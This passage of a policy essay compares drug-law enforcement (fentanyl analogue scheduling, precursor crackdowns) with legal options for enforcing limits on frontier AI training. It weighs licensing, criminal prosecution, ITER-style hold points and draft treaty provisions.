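Overdose data do not support long sentences either. The Pew Charitable Trusts compared American states in 2018 and found no significant relationship between drug imprisonment and drug use or overdose deaths. States differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about cause. Ray and colleagues (2023) studied Indianapolis and found that in the week after an opioid seizure, there were about twice as many fatal overdoses as expected within 500 meters of it. One explanation is that users who lose their regular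 dealer buy drugs of unknown strength from someone else.

Drug control is hard to enforce in large part because new markets replace the ones that authorities close. Law360's *Dark Web Marketplace Co-Founder Gets 40 Years In Prison* reports the October 2026 sentencing of the co-creator of Empire Market, an online market for drugs and stolen data. The site had grown to $430 million after the authorities closed an earlier one, AlphaBay, in 2017.

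#### Cutting off ingredients

Action against the makers' suppliers has had larger effects. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two companies that may have provided more than half the ingredients for American methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent, and methamphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by half. But the price returned to normal within four months, and purity and admissions had largely recovered within 18 months.

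Something similar may have happened with fentanyl. US overdose deaths fell sharply after mid-2023. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in Science in January 2026, argues that the drug became scarcer, possibly because China acted against chemical suppliers. Wider use of overdose antidotes and treatment could also explain part of the fall, and researchers have not settled how much each contributed.

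### New molecules outside the definition

A criminal drug law has to specify which substances it covers. A chemist can sometimes change part of a banned molecule to make an analogue, a drug with similar effects that the law does not list.

Congress tried to close this gap in 1986 with a law that treats a substance as banned if it is "substantially similar" to certain banned drugs in structure and effect and the seller intends people to consume it. Sellers responded with labels such as "not for human consumption". Similarity was also hard to prove. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado threw out charges over a stimulant because even the government's chemists disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also prove the defendant knew either that the substance was controlled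 or which features brought it under the 1986 law.

The DEA can also ban a substance temporarily while it completes the normal procedure. It did this for acetyl fentanyl in 2015, for butyryl fentanyl and then furanyl fentanyl in 2016, and for cyclopropyl fentanyl in January 2018. Each ban left manufacturers other variants to try. In February 2018 the agency temporarily banned the whole family of fentanyl variants, defined by five ways of altering the molecule, and Congress made the ban permanent in 2025.

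The broader definition seems to have curbed the fentanyl variants it targeted. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that police and other authorities came across these variants about 90 percent less often in 2018 and 2019 than in the two years before. But deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to about 74,000 in 2022, mainly because traffickers supplied ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal to sell without registration. Other traffickers moved to nitazenes, a separate family of opioids that the definition does not cover.

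### What carries over to AI training

AI developers would also look for work just outside the legal definition, and much of it would be lawful. They could use more efficient methods to stay under a computation limit, train a small model on a larger one's answers, or give a model more computation when it answers questions instead of when it trains.

Experience with fentanyl suggests that a legal definition matters most to people who want to stay within the law. Established AI companies would probably study the wording closely and design their training runs around it. An outsider that had already decided to break the law would have less reason to do so, just as traffickers went back to ordinary fentanyl.

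A numerical limit, like a list of named drugs, gives clear notice but leaves obvious gaps. A rule against any model "substantially similar" to a banned one would cover more, but experts could disagree over test results as badly as they did over the molecule in *Forbes*. Prosecutors should therefore enforce the numerical limit, while an agency uses the broader standard to order a developer to stop, with criminal penalties only if the developer disobeys.

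The DEA's power to ban drugs temporarily is another useful model. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to give the Attorney General this power, even though it lets an official decide what is a crime. An AI agency could similarly lower a training threshold for two years if it published advance notice and Congress had set criteria for the decision. The FRONTIER Act includes no such power, since it lets the Under Secretary only raise thresholds.

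The finding that prison has a weak effect on drug prices applies much less well to frontier AI training. Millions of people buy illegal drugs, so when police arrest a dealer, someone else has a reason to take over the customers. Few organizations could replace an outsider that had 120,000 chips, and arresting the outsider's managers would probably end the project.

Small-scale drug production is also a poor guide to frontier training. A small laboratory can make fentanyl, and a parcel can carry thousands of doses, whereas the hypothetical training run needs 170 megawatts for four months. The closest match is the methamphetamine case of 1995, because the drug's ingredients, like AI chips, came from a small number of suppliers. Traffickers soon found other sources of ingredients, but an outsider would struggle to find another source of 120,000 advanced chips.

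The comparison with drugs becomes stronger once a model has been trained. Anyone with stolen weights can copy them easily and modify them on far fewer chips than it took to train the original. Police trying to stop people from trading those copies would face many of the problems they have with drugs.

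## How would the two be combined if only one developer may train frontier models?

An agency can suspend a license or enforce its conditions only against someone who holds one. If the law lets only one developer train frontier models, the state would need criminal law to deal with anyone else who tries. It could use almost every tool against the licensed developer, but it might hesitate to revoke the license because that would end the whole program.

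### Which tools reach which people

Engineers carry out a frontier training run, and a cloud provider may own the chips. The table shows how well criminal bans and licensing each work on the sole licensee, an outsider, the engineers and the cloud provider.

| Tool | Sole licensee | Its staff | Cloud provider | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License conditions and inspections | Works: it must report and admit inspectors | Works if staff need personal licenses | Works if providers need a license too | Fails: it has no license |
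| Suspension and revocation | Suspension works; the threat of revocation is weak | Works on personal licenses, one person at a time | Works, but harms its other customers | Fails: the agency has nothing to withdraw |
| Civil penalty | Weak if public money funds the developer | Weak: the employer can cover it | Works: rent from one run rarely justifies the risk | Weak if it is hidden or has few assets |
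| Order to stop | Works: the agency knows the site | Works on those who know of the order | Works: it can cut off computing power | Weak unless police or a provider enforce it |
| Ban on supplying chips | Works slowly: it already has chips | Little effect | Works: it needs new chips to stay in business | Works until it has a full cluster |
| Prosecution | Weak if the developer has immunity | Works, unless immunity covers them | Works if it knew about the illegal run | Works: police can search, seize and arrest |

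Licensing cloud providers can help police enforce a criminal ban on frontier training by anyone except the permitted developer. The licensing agency can require providers to report large customers, and police can use those reports to identify possible violators. A firm that owns its chips avoids this check unless the law also requires licenses for large data centers.

Personal licenses would let the agency remove one manager without stopping the program. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licenses reactor operators individually. But an engineer who secretly copies the model weights for an outsider has little reason to care about losing a license, so the state would have to prosecute.

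### The enforcement pyramid

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite developed what is probably the best-known theory of when regulators should use severe sanctions. They recommend an enforcement pyramid, in which the regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion and moves up only if the firm doesn't cooperate. Their standard example goes from persuasion to a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, license suspension and finally license revocation. As *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* explains, the mild steps appeal to people's sense of social responsibility, and coercion is the last resort.

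The theory relies on a firm and its regulator dealing with each other repeatedly. Most firms cooperate early because they know the regulator can escalate, and the regulator saves its effort for the few that don't. A range of sanctions makes escalation believable. If the regulator could only close a firm down, the firm might guess that the regulator would never do so over a late report.

The evidence for the pyramid is limited. *Responsive regulation*, a page on Braithwaite's website, lists the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues among the evidence that the approach works. That review supports mixing different measures, but it is based on weak studies and provides little evidence about breaches that could cause permanent harm.

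Such a breach is a serious problem for the theory, because a regulator that starts gently needs time to see how the firm responds. Suppose the sole licensee trains past its compulsory stop on day 60, as in version A of the invented case. The agency spends a week on persuasion, allows two weeks for a reply to a warning letter, and takes 30 days to impose a fine. By then, on day 111, the developer has completed 4.6×10^26 of its planned 5×10^26 operations.

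Braithwaite treats starting at the base as a presumption that regulators can set aside in serious cases. But regulators may not know whether a case is serious until they have investigated it. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) lists other approaches that could help, including examining why a firm has not complied and directing enforcement according to risk.

The agency could avoid the difficulty by having a missed report automatically suspend training. It could then use the pyramid only to choose a sanction, starting with a letter for an honest miscount but referring a falsified log directly to prosecutors. A false alarm that idled the hypothetical firm's chips for three days would cost about $17 million, which the state could afford to reimburse.

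The enforcement pyramid is poorly suited to firms other than the licensed developer. A warning letter gives a secret developer time to move its model weights, and the top two steps in the standard example, license suspension and revocation, don't apply to a firm without a license. Persuasion makes sense only for a firm that seems to have crossed the limit by mistake.

Escalation between countries raises a different concern. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (Braithwaite, 2014) examines the criticism that some claims of responsive regulatory theory become false when the final sanction is violent. A state that expects an attack on its data centers may hide them instead of cooperating.

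### Running an agency case and a prosecution together

The agency will usually open a case against the sole licensee, and can refer it to prosecutors if it suspects a crime. An agency with only one licensee may be reluctant to refer a case, because a scandal would also embarrass the officials who approved the training run. The statute could therefore require referral for a short list of breaches, such as false reports, undeclared clusters and training after a stop order.

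#### Sharing evidence

Prosecutors can generally use what an agency has collected. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), company officers answered the government's written questions in a civil case about mislabeled products, and prosecutors later used the answers to help convict them. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. It suggested that the result might differ if the government had brought the civil case solely to get evidence for a prosecution, or had failed to tell the defendants that it was considering one.

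In *United States v. Stringer* (2008), the Securities and Exchange Commission had given witnesses a standard form warning them that it might pass their information to prosecutors. A federal appeals court let the prosecution continue, although officials had not volunteered that a criminal investigation was under way. An AI agency could protect itself in the same way by putting this warning in the license and repeating it at every interview.

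Grand jury secrecy limits what prosecutors can share with the agency, so the agency should make its own copy of the training logs before a grand jury demands them. Judges sometimes pause a civil case until the related criminal case is over, partly to keep defendants from using the civil case to find out what prosecutors know. A pause does little harm if only a fine is at stake, but it should never suspend an order to stop training.

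#### Civil penalties followed by prosecution

The Fifth Amendment's Double Jeopardy Clause bars prosecuting or punishing someone twice for the same crime. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hudson v. United States* (1997) determines how the clause applies when an agency acts first. In 1989 a federal bank regulator accused three Oklahoma bank officials of arranging improper loans. They paid between $12,500 and $16,500 each and accepted limits on working in banking. Prosecutors later indicted them for essentially the same conduct. According to Melenyzer's *Double jeopardy protection from civil sanctions after Hudson v. United States* (1999), a trial judge dismissed the indictments as a second punishment.

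The Supreme Court allowed the prosecution because the first proceedings had been civil. Courts first ask whether the legislature meant the penalty to be civil. If it did, they treat the penalty as criminal only on the "clearest proof" that it really is, according to Punch and Jurists' *Hudson v. U.S*. A firm facing a civil penalty may still have a right to a jury under *Jarkesy*, but that doesn't make the penalty a criminal punishment that would bar a later prosecution.

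An AI agency could therefore fine the sole licensee or ban a manager immediately, and prosecutors could bring charges years later. The agency could also seek a civil penalty after an acquittal, because jurors may have thought the accused probably broke the law without being sure of it. Sardegna, a staff member at the Securities and Exchange Commission, cites a January 1998 press report that the commission might seek civil fines in some cases that prosecutors were also pursuing.

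European law is less permissive about punishing the same conduct through both administrative and criminal proceedings. In *Grande Stevens v. Italy* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights treated a market regulator's heavy fines as criminal and found that a later prosecution violated the right not to be tried twice. In *A and B v. Norway* (2016), it accepted two sets of proceedings because they were closely connected in substance and time. If the sole licensee were in Europe, the agency and prosecutors would have to coordinate from the start.

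### When the only license is too valuable to revoke

A government would probably create a sole licensee because it considered the work important. It might rely on the licensee's models for defense or medicine, or fear that a foreign rival would pull ahead. The licensee would know this. Regulators let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant keep running partly to limit its owner's losses, even though the country had about a hundred other reactors.

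Suppose the license is worth $40 billion to the developer, and the developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the agency would revoke it for a serious breach. The expected loss from revocation is then $400 million. A 90-day suspension would cost the developer about $520 million in idle chips, so a suspension it considers certain would deter it more than the small chance of revocation, and would be easier for the government to carry out.

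The agency could make the threat of suspension more believable by keeping suspensions narrow. It might forbid new training but let the developer keep offering models that had already passed their tests. The public would keep most of the benefits of those models, and officials would face less pressure to give in. Drug regulators did something similar when they suspended an opioid distributor's sales from some of its warehouses but not others.

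Removing the managers responsible for a violation lets the program continue, and an outside monitor can then check whether their replacements behave differently. ZTE accepted both measures in 2018 to end the ban on its American supplies. A license could set out these steps in advance so that the agency would not have to negotiate them during a crisis.

The government could also own the laboratory and hire a company to run it. The US Department of Energy does this at Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons. After security and management failures there, the department opened the contract to competition, and in 2006 a new consortium took over from the University of California. The laboratory stayed open and kept most of its staff. But the university was a leading member of the new consortium, so even the threat of replacing the operator may be weaker than it looks when few organizations have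 the necessary skills.

Keeping a second developer on standby would make the threat to revoke the license more credible. But that developer would need experienced staff and would probably have to train some frontier models itself, which would defeat much of the purpose of having only one licensee.

### Can a national agency control an international developer?

The sole licensee might be an international organization, which national courts often cannot try. Such an organization can still agree to follow its host country's law. ITER, a fusion experiment that seven partners are building in southern France, agreed to follow French nuclear safety law.

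Grammatico-Vidal's *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation* describes ITER's legal immunities. ITER is immune from lawsuits and the enforcement of judgments for its official acts, with some exceptions. French officials, including judges and inspectors, may not enter its premises without its consent. Its staff also have immunity, and its director-general has the privileges of a head of a diplomatic mission. People who work there for outside contractors lack this immunity and remain subject to ordinary French law.

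Article 14 of the ITER Agreement requires the organization to obey French law on nuclear safety, licensing, radiation protection and several related matters. Article 12 adds that immunity does not reduce this duty. But having to obey the law does not mean the organization has consented to be tried for breaking it. Immunity for the organization and its staff can be waived only if ITER's own council finds that the waiver would not harm the interests of the organization or its members.

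France and ITER needed further agreements to give inspectors access to the site. A headquarters agreement, which entered into force in April 2008, covered nuclear inspections, and a separate protocol signed in January 2009 covered workplace inspectors. An AI consortium would need such rules before its first training run, because the whole run could finish during a delay of a few months.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the French–Swiss border, has a looser arrangement. France does not classify it as a nuclear operator, so CERN agreed to provide safety guarantees equivalent to those in French law without becoming subject to that law. An AI consortium might prefer this arrangement, but the host country would find it harder to order the consortium to stop.

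#### The French regulator and ITER's hold point

France authorized ITER's construction in 2012. The following year, the French nuclear regulator set several hold points, stages that the builder may not begin without the regulator's consent. In February 2021, ITER asked to start assembling the tokamak, the ring-shaped machine in which fusion will take place. The regulator had a year to examine the request.

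In a letter of January 25, the regulator refused to lift the hold point and said that assembly could not begin (ASN 2022). ITER planned to produce more neutrons than the facility's design limit allowed. Its radiation maps did not show that workers would be safe, and its calculations for the building left out some recent changes in weight. The first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber at the center of the machine, also had the wrong dimensions. The regulator urged ITER not to do anything to those sections that would be hard to reverse.

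Perrier (2022), ITER's head of safety and quality, wrote in *Tokamak assembly hold point* that the forbidden step was welding the first two sections together, which ITER considered irreversible. He said the decision had not yet affected the schedule. In May 2022 ITER lowered the first section into the assembly pit, which was still reversible. ASN's 2022 report mentions this but does not describe it as a breach. An AI license would need to be equally clear about which step is forbidden, such as any further change to the model's weights.

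ITER still had no permission at the end of 2025. By then it had placed three of the vessel's nine sections in the pit and planned to apply again in 2026, according to ASNR, the regulator's successor. The refusal caused only part of this delay. At the end of 2022 ITER announced manufacturing defects and corrosion that needed repair, so it would have lost much of the time anyway.

The case is still good evidence that a national agency can restrain an international organization. The regulator withheld consent for the next step, and ITER had to show that the step was safe. The regulator did not need to fine ITER, take it to court or threaten to end a project that seven partners were paying for. Inspections also continued, including one by ASNR in August 2025.

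ITER had more reason to cooperate than an AI developer might, because it could not weld a huge steel vessel in secret and no rival was about to finish first. An AI hold point would need physical controls, such as a data center that supplies computing power in blocks and releases the next block only after the agency consents. The review would also have to take days instead of a year.

A sole licensee may also gain influence over the rules that apply to it. ASN reported in 2024 that it would redefine ITER's hold points to suit a new research plan. In April 2026 the regulator exempted the vacuum vessel from pressure-equipment rules, according to the ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026). The exemption was technically sound because electromagnetic forces matter more to the vessel's design than coolant pressure does. But an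 agency that writes rules for one developer should publish its reasons, so outsiders can judge whether an exception is a favor.

#### Prosecuting the organization's people

An AI treaty could waive immunity in advance for listed crimes, such as training after a stop order or giving model weights to an outsider. Otherwise, the consortium's council would have to decide during an emergency whether to waive its own director's immunity.

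In the United States, the Supreme Court narrowed the default immunity of international organizations in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019). They now have the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments, which people can sue over some commercial activities. An organization's founding treaty can provide more protection, so the negotiators would still have to decide how much to include.

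### What two proposals ask of domestic law

Hausenloy and colleagues would have member states require cloud providers to block training runs above a certain size, except at their proposed consortium. They think this needs no new monitoring within each country, because providers already track large runs for business reasons. That seems too optimistic, because a provider can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long but may not know whether the customer is training a model. A customer can also split the work among several providers. To make the ban last, Hausenloy and colleagues would also track the supply of AI chips and restrict their export to countries that don't comply.

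The consortium's scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and could not do similar work after leaving. *Taking control* adds security clearances. These rules protect secrets, but they could frighten staff who want to report a breach. Domestic law should let them tell the licensing agency anything without risking prosecution. It would also need to override some employment law, because California, where many AI researchers live, voids most non-compete agreements.

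The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, proposes a stricter system. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require every member state to prohibit training above 10^24 operations, or above 10^23 for further training of an existing model. The treaty would not create a sole developer at first, but the institute suggests a globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions later.

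For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the draft works like a licensing regime. A developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom can refuse. A US developer would have no obvious way to challenge a Chinese inspector's refusal in court, so Congress might need to have an American agency issue the formal decision and defend it in court.

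The draft's article on training requires states to ban large runs but doesn't specify whether the penalties should be criminal or civil. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, requires its members to pass criminal laws and apply them to their citizens abroad. An AI treaty could copy that requirement so that outsiders couldn't move to the member state with the mildest penalties.

Two of the treaty's provisions would cause problems in an American criminal court. The first presumes that anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors to presume a defendant's intent in a way that relieves prosecutors of proving it. Congress could avoid this problem by making any unauthorized training run above the limits a crime, whatever its purpose.

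The treaty would also let the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately, for 30 days, if waiting would pose a security risk. A lawful training run could suddenly become unlawful. An agency could reasonably order the developer to stop at once, but prosecutors should have to show that the developer continued after receiving notice.

The draft's chip rule would be easier to enforce than its training limits. It bans clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At the speed assumed in the invented case, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so police could charge someone for an unmonitored cluster long before it produced a prohibited model. They would only have to count the chips and show that nobody had declared them.

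### Should criminal law or licensing do most of the work?

If only one developer is licensed, almost everyone who could break the law is outside the licensing system, which favors relying mainly on criminal law. Police can search buildings, seize chips and arrest people who have never dealt with the licensing agency. Criminal charges also make extradition possible, since countries usually hand over suspects only for conduct that is a serious crime in both places. Prosecutors are also less exposed than the agency to capture by the licensed developer.

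Supporters of licensing can reply that police need leads, and that most will come from regulated chip sellers, data centers and cloud providers. A criminal ban also does not check the sole licensee's lawful training, which might produce a dangerous model without anyone committing a crime. The state could add inspections and points where training must stop until it is approved, but it would then have a licensing regime.

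The case for relying mainly on licensing is that the sole licensee will do most of the frontier training and so may pose most of the danger. Through regular inspections, the agency can learn how the licensee's models work and stop a run before anyone has proved intent. If the state also licenses large data centers, the agency can detect many unlicensed developers early.

Critics can answer that an agency with one licensee is unusually easy to capture. It has no other developer to compare the licensee with, and its staff may have no work if the program closes. Congress faced a related problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974 Congress split the commission and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A separate AI agency would also be safer from capture than one inside the department that runs the project, but it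 would still have only one developer to learn from.

The balance between licensing and criminal enforcement could shift as training becomes more efficient. The draft treaty's drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an outsider could match the hypothetical 120,000-chip run with about 1,500 chips after four years. An agency that licensed only the largest data centers would miss such a cluster, so the state would have to license much smaller sites or rely more on police, informants and the threat of prison.
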